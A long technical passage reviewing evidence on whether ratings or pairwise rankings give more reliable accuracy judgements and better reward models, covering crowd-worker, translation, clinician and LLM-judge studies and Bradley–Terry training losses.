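Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, found that crowd workers could not disregard a confident tone when judging accuracy on its own. If the premise about attention is right, they should have been able to. The researchers instructed language models to answer in several styles, including cautious and authoritative. Crowd workers marked whether each response contained a factual error, and the researchers checked a sample of 300 responses themselves, about 60 in each style. The table leaves out responses in which the model refused to answer.

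| Style | Factual errors according to crowd workers | Factual errors according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% of responses | 12.5% of responses |
| No style instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowd workers found the fewest errors in the authoritative responses, where the researchers found the most. Even if every error the workers marked was real, they caught only about 9% of the flawed authoritative responses, compared with 57% of the flawed cautious ones. The researchers' figures are rough because the samples were small and the checkers knew the hypothesis, but only a very large mistake in those figures could explain the gap.

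The instructions recommended checking facts on Wikipedia or Google, but the workers' pay suggests that they did little of this. They earned £0.60 for each pair of responses and a median of more than £13 an hour, so the median worker spent less than three minutes reading two responses and looking for seven kinds of error in each.

This is evidence against the premise for human annotators, though not a complete test of it. The workers labelled each response individually but saw two at a time, and nobody ranked the responses by accuracy. Ranking might have made the effect of tone even stronger. Tripathi and colleagues found that assertive rewrites influenced LLM judges much more when they compared responses than when they scored each one separately, and the separate scores mostly stayed the same. No equivalent result exists for people, and the crowd workers' errors show that labelling responses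 separately offers little protection if annotators don't check the facts.

Workers' overall impressions of a response also affected their accuracy labels. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues included responses that a model had written for a different prompt. Workers marked more factual errors in these responses, even though the instructions defined factuality as independent of the request. They had apparently decided that the responses were bad and then assumed that they were also factually wrong.

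Overall scores were a poor substitute for accuracy labels. Another group of workers rated the same responses from 1 to 5 on whatever criteria they thought important. A refusal to answer lowered these scores the most, while a factual error had a much smaller effect. In the experiment with different styles, overall quality correlated at 0.68 with how assertive a response seemed.

People who looked for specific errors before giving an overall score gave scores that tracked those errors more closely. A developer who wants preferences to reflect accuracy could therefore have annotators check each response for errors first. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) uses a similar procedure for questions with objective answers. An LLM sees each response alone and labels it correct or incorrect, and a human annotator then reads both responses and gives a preference. This saves the annotator time, but mistakes in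 the LLM's labels may carry over into the human preferences.

### Ratings and rankings of summaries

The study that comes closest to directly testing rating against ranking for judging accuracy used summaries rather than chatbot answers. In *Investigating Crowdsourcing Protocols for Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, Tang, Fabbri and colleagues (2021) had crowd workers judge whether AI-written summaries were consistent with the news articles they summarised. They used 100 articles from CNN/DailyMail, where summaries are about three sentences long, and 100 from XSum, where summaries are a single sentence. Four models summarised each article.

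Workers either rated every summary from 1 to 5 or used best-worst scaling, picking the most and least consistent of the four summaries. The researchers also tried a ten-point scale and a weighted form of best-worst scaling, in which workers scored the gap between the best and worst summaries on a three-point scale. Three workers judged each summary. Alpha measures agreement on individual summaries, and split-half reliability here measures the stability of the four models' overall scores.

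| Format | CNN/DailyMail: alpha | CNN/DailyMail: split-half | XSum: alpha | XSum: split-half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings from 1 to 5 | 0.04 | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.93 |
| Ratings from 1 to 10 | 0.13 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| Best-worst scaling | 0.16 | 0.88 | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| Weighted best-worst scaling | 0.29 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.93 |

On CNN/DailyMail, best-worst scaling was clearly more reliable than five-point ratings. On XSum the two were close, with ratings slightly ahead on split-half reliability, and the ten-point scale beat plain best-worst scaling on both measures. Small differences in split-half reliability mean little because each figure is a correlation across only four models.

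Tang and colleagues attribute the contrast between the datasets to how much the summaries varied in quality. The four models' average ratings ranged only from 3.86 to 4.02 on CNN/DailyMail, but from 2.79 to 3.43 on XSum. Tang and colleagues suggest that best-worst scaling made workers distinguish between similar summaries that they would otherwise have given the same score of 5. This is the opposite of the argument that forced choices create arbitrary winners. If all the CNN/DailyMail choices had been arbitrary, workers would have agreed no more often than by chance, and alpha would have been about zero.

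The workers must therefore have responded to something in common, but it may not have been accuracy. They could have noticed small factual errors, or shared a taste for fluent summaries or for ones that copied the article's wording. Without an independent check of the summaries, we can't tell which from the higher agreement. Agreement was also low in absolute terms. For 75% of the CNN/DailyMail summaries, the three workers didn't all agree on whether the summary was best, worst or neither, compared with 84% if they had picked at random.

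The comparison also understates how well ratings can work, because the researchers didn't convert them into preferences. Workers used different parts of the scale, especially on CNN/DailyMail, where two workers' score ranges overlapped by 67% on average, compared with 88% on XSum. Such differences reduce alpha for raw scores but mostly cancel out in preferences inferred from them. Agreement on those preferences would probably have been higher than 0.04, though perhaps still lower than for best-worst scaling.

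Converting the scores would still leave a lot of noise. When 43 workers repeated their ratings a week later, the scores changed by an average of 0.92 points, more than the gap between the best and worst models on either dataset. Tang and colleagues give no equivalent figure for best-worst scaling.

The weighted version had the highest alpha on both datasets. It still requires workers to pick a best and a worst summary, but it lets them say when they see almost no difference between the two. This suggests that letting annotators mark a preference as slight can avoid much of the harm from forced choice. The weights also change the scores used to calculate alpha, so some of the increase may come from the calculation.

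All four summaries of an article were in the same batch in every format, so even the people giving ratings could compare them. The experiment therefore tests different ways of answering, not whether workers should see summaries separately. It also can't show that ranking is better for checkable properties in general. Tang and colleagues cite an earlier study in which rankings were more reliable for coherence but less reliable for repetition. An annotator can find repetition, like a factual error, in one summary without seeing another.

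### Marking errors with both translations in view

Raters can judge each response on its own merits while seeing both. In the study by Song and colleagues, translators saw two translations side by side and marked each one's errors separately against the source text. Seeing both made their marking more consistent.

It also changed which errors they found. The table counts the errors that translators marked in the same set of translations.

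| | Chinese to English: one at a time | Chinese to English: side by side | English to German: one at a time | English to German: side by side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major accuracy errors | 2,120 | 3,027 | 1,652 | 1,695 |
| All accuracy errors | 3,708 | 4,225 | 3,246 | 3,263 |
| All errors | 13,275 | 9,779 | 9,977 | 9,457 |

For Chinese to English, translators marked 43% more major accuracy errors when they saw two translations at once, even though they marked fewer errors overall. Part of the increase came from translators classifying some errors as accuracy problems that they had previously put under style or terminology. But Song and colleagues reviewed 50 passages from the system with the largest increase, and found many accuracy errors that the translators had missed when they saw one translation at a time.

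A second translation can reveal an error by differing from the first, as with the two dates for penicillin. But it barely helped for English to German, where translators found only 3% more major accuracy errors. Song and colleagues suggest that accuracy is a bigger challenge when the languages are less closely related. The translators may also have become stricter about accuracy in the year between the two rounds of annotation, which could also explain the Chinese results. A higher count doesn't prove that every additional error was real.

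Marking errors in translations side by side took about 20% more time per translation than marking them one at a time, while choosing the better translation without marking errors took about 60% less. A developer who only needs to know which system is better may prefer the faster format. But a translator who only picks a winner leaves no record of what they checked, so nobody can tell whether they chose it for its accuracy or its style.

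### Ranking models and labelling pairs

Comparisons that are unreliable on individual pairs can still rank models correctly. Remeli and Hardt (2026), in *Correct Looks Better*, tested this with LLM judges on five benchmarks with known answers, ranking between 10 and 27 models on each. The judge saw two models' answers to a question, but not the right answer, and chose the one it was more confident was correct. The researchers fitted a Bradley–Terry model to these choices and compared the resulting ranking with the models' true accuracy.

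With the small open model gpt-oss-20b as the judge, the rankings matched closely on four of the five benchmarks, with only 6% to 9% of model pairs in the wrong order. The exception was SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, of which gpt-oss-20b itself could answer only 4.9%. On SimpleQA, 20% of model pairs were in the wrong order, compared with 38% when the same judge instead labelled each answer correct or incorrect.

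Remeli and Hardt conclude that comparison is more robust when a judge is weak. Of the four weak judges they tested on SimpleQA, three ranked models better by comparing answers than by labelling them, but two of those results are weak evidence. For gpt-oss-120b, the difference was small. For Microsoft's phi-4, comparisons gave a ranking only slightly better than random, and labels did worse mainly because phi-4 marked most refusals to answer as incorrect. Labels gave a clearly better ranking for Google's Gemma 3, and also for o3, a much stronger judge that could answer 59% of the questions. On the other four benchmarks, gpt-oss-20b's labels ranked the models slightly better than its comparisons did.

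A judge can rank models correctly even when many of its verdicts on individual pairs are unreliable. Suppose one model answers 80% of questions correctly and another 50%, independently. Both are right on 40% of questions and both are wrong on 10%, so half of all pairs don't differ in accuracy. Suppose also that the judge picks the correct answer 70% of the time when only one is correct, and chooses at random otherwise. The better model wins 56% of comparisons, and after 1,000 questions it will almost certainly be ahead. But the judge prefers a correct answer to an incorrect one in only 35% of comparisons. It prefers the incorrect answer in another 15%, and chooses at random in the remaining 50%.

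In about 58% of answer pairs in the benchmarks, both answers were right or both were wrong, and the judge had no tie option. These pairs alone still produced a fairly good ranking, with 16% of model pairs in the wrong order. One reason was echo, Remeli and Hardt's term for when a model fails to stop after its answer and repeats itself. Less accurate models tended to do this more, so a judge that chose the less repetitive answer also tended to favour the more accurate model.

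An experiment with o3 as the judge confirmed that repetition affected its choices. When neither answer repeated itself, o3 chose the first answer 65% of the time. Adding repetition to the first answer reduced this to 29%, and adding it to the second raised it to 81%. When exactly one answer was correct, repetition had no clear effect. The arbitrary preferences happened to be useful in this case, but they did not show which of two correct answers was more accurate. They would also stop being useful if a developer trained a less accurate model not to repeat itself.

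These benchmarks have short, definite answers, and no people acted as judges. The result supports using comparisons to rank models on such questions, but not treating each comparison as an accuracy label.

### Preferences from clinicians' ratings

*Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (Lamparth, Grabb and colleagues, 2025) presents a mental-health dataset that shows how developers can build preferences from expert ratings. Clinicians wrote 203 questions about psychiatric practice, each with five possible answers. Most questions had one correct answer, but 57, about the urgency of a patient's condition or how to document care, had several plausible ones. Eight clinicians rated how valid they thought each answer to these 57 questions was, on a scale from 0 to 100. They gave 657 sets of ratings, or about 11.5 per question.

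The clinicians saw all five options together but were instructed to treat each one independently, since several could be valid. The interface shuffled the options and started each slider at a random position so that order and starting position would not consistently favour one option.

Lamparth and colleagues then converted each clinician's scores into comparisons. An option won if it scored higher by any margin, and equal scores produced no comparison. They fitted a version of the Bradley–Terry model that allows for differences in how sharply clinicians separated the options. The model gives the probability that experts would prefer each option, which preserves their disagreement better than a single "best" answer would.

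The rule has two weaknesses. It has no margin for nearly equal scores, so 71 against 70 counts as a win just as 95 against 5 does. It also drops ties, so if every clinician scored two options 90, there would be no data for comparing them. The researchers had reason to distrust some ties, because a clinician with a clear favourite might give the others the same low score without much thought.

The conversion also loses information about which options are simply wrong. Most questions had one or two options that broke clinical procedure or contained a factual mistake, such as an incorrect billing code. One expert identified these options, and the researchers set their probabilities to zero by hand. The model had already given most, but not all, of them less than 20%, the probability each of five equal options would receive. If the clinicians had also marked unacceptable options while rating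 them, the researchers could have relied on several experts to identify the errors.

This procedure suits questions where experts reasonably disagree. Agreement on individual questions, measured by alpha, ranged from slightly below zero to 0.8, and the researchers kept even the questions with low agreement to capture ambiguity. Clinicians did not rank the options directly, so the dataset doesn't show whether ratings produced more reliable preferences than rankings would have.

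### No direct test with chatbot answers

No published study appears to have compared people's accuracy ratings and rankings of the same chatbot answers to see which are more reliable or more often right. Some researchers have collected both kinds of judgement for other purposes. In *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2023), which describes Google's Med-PaLM 2, physicians and lay people rated individual answers to medical questions. Raters also compared pairs of answers, and one question was which answer better reflected the scientific and clinical consensus. But the questions differed between the two formats. For individual answers, raters judged separately whether an answer contained correctly recalled facts and whether it contained incorrectly recalled ones, while the comparisons combined the two.

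*Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) also asked experts to rank three long AI-written reports by overall preference and to evaluate them on individual metrics. Any difference between the two sets of results could therefore come from the different questions as much as from the different formats.

A direct test would need some pairs with an error planted in one answer and others in which both answers are correct. The same annotators would judge accuracy by rating and by ranking, with a tie option and the same access to sources. Recording which claims they looked up would show whether people who rank answers stop after checking one answer. The case for separate accuracy ratings depends heavily on the assumption that they do, which is plausible but has not yet been tested.

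## What the choice of format does to reward models and system comparisons

A reward model learns from the judgements the developer collected, including false ties and arbitrary winners. The harm these cause depends partly on the training method, which differs for ratings and preferences.

### Two training losses

A training loss measures how far a model's output is from the label, and training adjusts the model to reduce it. For ratings, the usual loss is the squared error, and training with it is called regression. If an annotator gave response y to prompt x a score of s, and the reward model gives it r(x, y), then

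loss = (r(x, y) − s)²

For preferences, *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) describes the Bradley–Terry loss as the default. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the Bradley–Terry model assigns to the annotator's choice:

loss = log(1 + exp(r(rejected) − r(chosen)))

This is 0.69 when the two responses have equal rewards, 0.31 when the chosen response's reward is higher by 1, and 0.05 when it is higher by 3.

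Suppose an annotator rates two correct answers about penicillin 5 each. Regression pulls both rewards towards 5, so the reward model learns that the answers are equally good and both excellent. The Bradley–Terry loss has no label for a tie, so developers usually drop the pair, as Bansal and colleagues did. If the annotator has to pick a winner, the pair stays in the data and training pushes the two rewards apart. If annotators pick at random, these effects cancel out over many such pairs. But if they pick the longer answer in 80% of equal pairs, the loss is lowest when the longer answer's reward is 1.39 higher. The model would learn the same difference if annotators picked one answer 80% of the time because it was better.

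But regression can train the reward model on an annotator's mistakes. If the second answer gives the wrong year and the annotator misses it, the model learns to give a wrong answer full marks, whereas dropping the pair as a tie would have had no effect on the model.

The losses also produce different kinds of reward. Regression keeps rewards close to the annotators' scale, so a developer can discard every response that scores below 3. Adding 10 to the rewards of all responses to one prompt leaves the Bradley–Terry loss unchanged, so the labels don't make a reward of 2 mean the same for two different prompts. This supports the view in *HelpSteer2-Preference* that models trained with this loss are unsuitable for such thresholds. The rewards from that paper's best model ranged from −33.5 to 2.7. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026), however, describes Bradley–Terry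 models as suitable because they also score one response at a time.

In principle, good ratings are enough to predict preferences. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) proves that reducing the squared error of the rewards reduces an upper bound on the error in predicted preferences. For example, if every reward is within 0.2 of its true value, every predicted preference probability is within 0.1 of its true value. But the proof assumes that preferences follow from true scores, and it measures the error against those scores rather than against an annotator's noisy ratings.

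### Ratings and preferences for the same responses

In 2024, researchers at NVIDIA compared the two losses on the *HelpSteer2-Preference* data, in which human annotators had both rated and compared each pair of responses. They turned Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model, into a reward model in several ways and tested each version on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts that each come with a better and a worse response. The score is how often the reward model ranks the better response higher, averaged over four categories. In part of one category, GPT-4 rather than a person decided which response was better.

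| Training method | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Bradley–Terry, winner only | 91.5 |
| Bradley–Terry, with strength of preference as a required lead | 91.5 |
| Bradley–Terry, with strength of preference as a weight | 92.7 |
| Regression, then weighted Bradley–Terry on preferences inferred from the ratings | 92.9 |
| Regression, then weighted Bradley–Terry on direct preferences | 93.7 |
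| The same, with the second stage's changes extrapolated further | 94.1 |

Regression beat plain Bradley–Terry by 1.5 points, but most of the gap closed once the loss accounted for the strength of each preference. The researchers coded preferences from 1 for "slightly better" to 3 for "much better". Multiplying the loss by this number gives a slight preference a third of the weight of a strong one, which should limit the damage from winners chosen arbitrarily. Requiring the preferred response to score higher by at least this number didn't help, perhaps because it heavily penalises some correct predictions. For example, when a "much better" response scores 1 higher, its loss is 2.13 with the required lead and 0.94 with the weight.

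The researchers conclude that the format hardly matters as long as the loss uses all the information in the labels. The remaining gap of 0.3 points is too small to contradict them, particularly because they reported the saved version of each model that scored best on RewardBench itself. Data cleaning mattered more. When they kept the 10% of pairs on which annotators disagreed widely, the 93.7 model's score fell to 92.7. Using all the annotations for each pair, instead of the three most similar, lowered it further to 92.3.

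All the models in the table score one response at a time, whichever labels they were trained on. The researchers also trained models to compare two responses and pick the better one, but none of these scored above 90.0.

### Preferences converted from ratings

NVIDIA's researchers also report that preferences inferred from ratings were "comparatively lackluster" for training Bradley–Terry models in their early experiments. They suggest that converting ratings into preferences loses any preference between responses with equal scores.

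The remark counts against inferred preferences, but the published tests are less clear evidence against them. In the table, direct preferences raised the score from 93.0 to 93.7, while inferred ones gave 92.9. Both versions started from a model already trained on the ratings from which the preferences were inferred, so only the direct preferences added new information. A second set of ratings might have helped just as much.

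Another test avoids this problem. The researchers trained the ordinary Llama model on each set of preferences with direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts a language model to favour the chosen responses without a separate reward model. GPT-4 models then judged the results on three benchmarks.

| Model | AlpacaEval: comparison with another model's answers | Arena Hard: comparison with another model's answers | MT-Bench: separate scores out of 10 |
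|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.1 | 55.7 | 8.22 |
| Trained on direct preferences | 40.4 | 52.8 | 8.66 |
| Trained on inferred preferences | 32.6 | 47.7 | 8.61 |

On the benchmarks where GPT-4 compared answers, training on direct preferences did better by 5 to 8 points, and training on inferred preferences made the model worse. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 scored each answer separately, the two were almost level. MT-Bench may be less sensitive, since all three models scored above 8, but the pattern would also appear if each way of judging favoured models trained on the same kind of label.

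These tests also say little about truly separate ratings, because the annotators had both responses in view when they scored them.

### Evaluations that favour the matching format

Bansal and colleagues found signs of such a match between training and evaluation when people judged the responses. They had too few human labels to train a reward model, so they collected about 24,600 ratings and 46,500 pairwise comparisons from GPT-3.5 and trained one reward model on each set. For each of 553 new instructions, Alpaca-7B wrote 64 responses, and each reward model selected the one it scored highest. People then judged the selected responses against those from DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model, either by ranking the two responses or by rating each one.

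The table shows how many percentage points each reward model added to Alpaca's win rate, compared with picking a response at random.

| How people judged the responses | Reward model trained on ratings | Reward model trained on rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking | 5.3 | 11.2 |
| Rating | 5.0 | 4.3 |

A developer who evaluated only by ranking would conclude that rankings are much better training data, while one who evaluated only by rating would see no real difference, since a gap of 0.7 points is well within chance. Ratings produce more ties, which could shrink every gain, but ties can't be the whole explanation because the gain from training on rankings fell by more than half when people switched to rating, while the gain from training on ratings barely changed.

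With only 553 instructions, even the 5.9-point gap under ranking is not far beyond what chance could produce. The pattern was clearer when GPT-3.5 judged the responses and the reward models used RoBERTa, a smaller network. Training on ratings won by 47.7% to 42.0% when GPT-3.5 rated the responses, and lost by 43.9% to 47.3% when it ranked them. But GPT-3.5 had also supplied the training labels, so it may have favoured responses that fit its own tendencies in each format. That can't fully explain the results with human judges unless people have the same tendencies.

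Bansal and colleagues also checked whether the training loss caused the mismatch. They converted GPT-3.5's ratings into preferences and trained a RoBERTa reward model on them with the same Bradley–Terry loss they had used for the rankings. When GPT-3.5 rated the responses, the model trained on inferred preferences won 46% of the time, compared with 42% for the one trained on direct rankings. When GPT-3.5 ranked them, the figures were 45% and 47.3%. The mismatch therefore seems to come from the judgements. Inferred preferences also did fairly well considering that 57% of the pairs tied and this loss could not use them.

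The results make it risky to choose a format by training a model on each and comparing them on a single evaluation. RewardBench tests reward models on pairs, yet regression on ratings did about as well there as the best single-stage Bradley–Terry model, which is somewhat reassuring.

### Training on ties and graded preferences

Dropping ties wastes data, and some developers drop slight preferences too. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan et al., 2024) reports that Meta's annotators for Llama 3 graded their preferences at four levels, and that Meta trained on the top two levels as if they were the same and discarded the rest.

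Liu, Pan and colleagues propose a loss that can use every label. Each label becomes a number z between 0 and 1, which represents the share of people who would prefer response A:

loss = −z × log P(A preferred to B) − (1 − z) × log P(B preferred to A)

A clear win for A has z = 1, which gives the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. A tie has z = 0.5, and the loss is lowest when the two rewards are equal. If "slightly better" means that 75% of people would prefer A, the loss is lowest when A's reward is 1.1 higher than B's. The researchers suggest telling annotators what percentage each label stands for.

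To test the idea, they simulated annotators using the scores of a large reward model. They sampled each label with the probability implied by those scores, so when ties weren't allowed, two responses with equal scores were equally likely to win. They then trained two small models and measured their accuracy on RewardBench.

| Labels available to the simulated annotator | Llama 3.2, 1B | Gemma 2, 2B |
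|---|---|---|
| A or B | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| A, tie or B | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| The exact probability | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Adding a tie option raised accuracy by about 3.5 points for both models, which gives some idea of how much accuracy is lost when winners are chosen at random. The benefit was much smaller on new pairs from the same source as the training data, where accuracy was between 93% and 94% with every kind of label.

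In a second experiment, Liu, Pan and colleagues kept the training set at 32,768 pairs and replaced some of the clear preferences with ties. Accuracy on RewardBench showed no consistent trend as the share of ties rose from zero to 75%. When every pair was a tie, accuracy fell below 50%, since a model can fit such data by giving every response the same reward. Up to 75%, the ties may have been nearly as useful as clear preferences, or the remaining clear preferences may have been enough on their own. Training on the clear preferences alone would have shown which.

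The theory behind the loss requires labels to be right on average. Winners picked by coin flip meet this condition, but winners picked by length and false ties from rounded ratings don't. By this standard, a tie inferred from ratings can do more lasting harm than a random winner. If 70% of people would prefer A but everyone scores both responses 4, the model is trained on z = 0.5 instead of 0.7, and adding annotators won't correct the error.

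Chen and colleagues tested what happens when a developer treats near-ties as wins. They had a language model write 32 translations of each sentence and scored them automatically. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair. Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO, with the slightly higher-scoring translation as the winner, lowered translation quality. Using a preference model that allows ties, such as Rao and Kupper's, avoided this loss and kept the trained model closer to the original. Results for summaries were similar.

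In *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, Liu, Ge and Zhu also found that training with a tie outcome beat plain Bradley–Terry, on pairs that language models had labelled as ties. For existing forced-choice data, where tied pairs are given a random winner, they propose correcting the loss because those random winners shrink the true differences between responses. With θ at 3, the shrinkage is at most 0.51, however large the true difference.

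Liu, Pan and colleagues consider a separate tie outcome unnecessary because a reward model only has to order responses, not predict how often people will call a tie. Their loss also avoids the extra parameter θ. None of the three studies trained on ties declared by people. People avoid ties or use them to mean different things, so the benefits in practice could be smaller.

### Trade-offs between prompts

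A perfectly reliable set of rankings would still leave out how much each preference matters. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method can always find the developer's preferred model from rankings alone. Their proof needs only two models and two prompts, as in this example:

| | Question about a drug dose | Request for a birthday poem |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | Correct dose | Dull poem |
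| Model B | Dangerous dose | Charming poem |

One developer runs a medical service and would pay $5 for a correct dose and 50 cents for a better poem. Another sells greeting cards and has the opposite priorities. Both rank the correct dose above the dangerous one and the charming poem above the dull one, so their preference data is identical. A training method that uses only this data must pick the same model for both developers, and that model will be wrong for one of them.

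The problem remains because training usually can't produce a model that is best on every prompt. When Whitfill and Slocum tracked the loss on 100 test examples during a DPO run, it ended higher than it began on 27 of them.

The Bradley–Terry model infers the size of a difference from how often people choose each response, so it can treat a trivial improvement and an important one as equally large. For example, nearly everyone would choose an answer without an obvious spelling mistake over the same answer with it, and nearly everyone would choose an answer with the correct dose over one with the wrong dose. Most datasets also have only one comparison per pair, so there is no frequency to measure for each pair. A developer could correct for the problem by giving medical prompts more weight, but that adds information that the rankings don't contain.

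Whitfill and Slocum instead asked five people to rank the two responses in each pair and say how much they would pay to get the better one. They collected more than 25,000 judgements. The payments were hypothetical, and some judgements were made relative to a reference improvement worth 1 instead of in dollars. Annotators reported that stating an amount took roughly 6% to 10% longer than ranking alone. To make the amounts comparable, the researchers divided each person's amounts by the standard deviation of that person's answers.

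These amounts differ from ordinary ratings. Annotators rate each response against what its own prompt asked for, so on a scale from 1 to 5, two birthday poems can score 1 and 5, just as two answers about a drug dose can. A score of 5 also isn't five times as good as a score of 1, whereas $5 is five times $1. Each amount also describes the difference between two responses that the annotator saw together. The argument therefore supports recording how strong a preference is, but not rating responses separately.

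The best test of the method used small sets of three prompts, so that people could say which of two whole models they preferred. A version of DPO that used the amounts matched people's preference in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for ordinary DPO. The two methods gave the same result in 88% of cases, and when they differed, the version that used the amounts was usually the one that matched people's preference.

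The results from training a full chatbot are weaker. On new pairs, the model trained with the amounts favoured the response people preferred 51.6% of the time, against 51.1% for the model trained without them. Weighting each pair by its stated value widened the gap to 56.7% against 52.8%, although that measure suits a model trained on such values. Ordinary DPO did better on pairs that differed mainly in style, as judged by the language model Claude. On Arena Hard, where an LLM judge compares a model's answers with GPT-4's, the win rates were 5.9% with the amounts and 3.8% without, a difference of only about ten wins in 500 prompts.

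### Collecting both formats

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, the reward model scored highest when trained first on ratings and then on direct preferences. The ratings gave the reward model a sensible starting point, and the preferences then separated responses that had received the same score. The reverse order reached only 92.2, less than ratings alone. The researchers attribute this to Bradley–Terry training spreading rewards over a range of about 40 points, which fits badly with ratings from 0 to 4.

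*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* uses comparisons and ratings for different purposes. The experts agreed more when comparing paintings than when rating them, so the researchers used the comparisons to rank the paintings. Comparisons alone don't show whether the best painting in a category is excellent or merely better than the rest. To show this, the researchers chose anchors, which are paintings at different points on the rating scale whose ratings the experts largely agreed on.

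They used the Elo system to calculate a score for each painting. After every pass through the comparisons, they moved the anchors' scores part of the way towards the experts' ratings. Finally, they converted each score q to the original five-point scale with an S-shaped curve fitted to the anchors:

final score = 1 + 4 / (1 + exp(−(a × q + b)))

A second method, based on a version of the Bradley–Terry model that allows ties, gave almost the same results. The average difference was 0.157 points with anchors and 0.282 without them. The methods agree partly because they used the same anchors, and their agreement doesn't show that the scores are correct. But the design needs reliable ratings for only a few items, so noise in the other ratings does little harm.

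A developer could do the same with AI responses, using anchors that experts have already checked for errors. An answer that gives the wrong year might win every comparison with worse answers, but the anchors would keep its score below a correct answer's.
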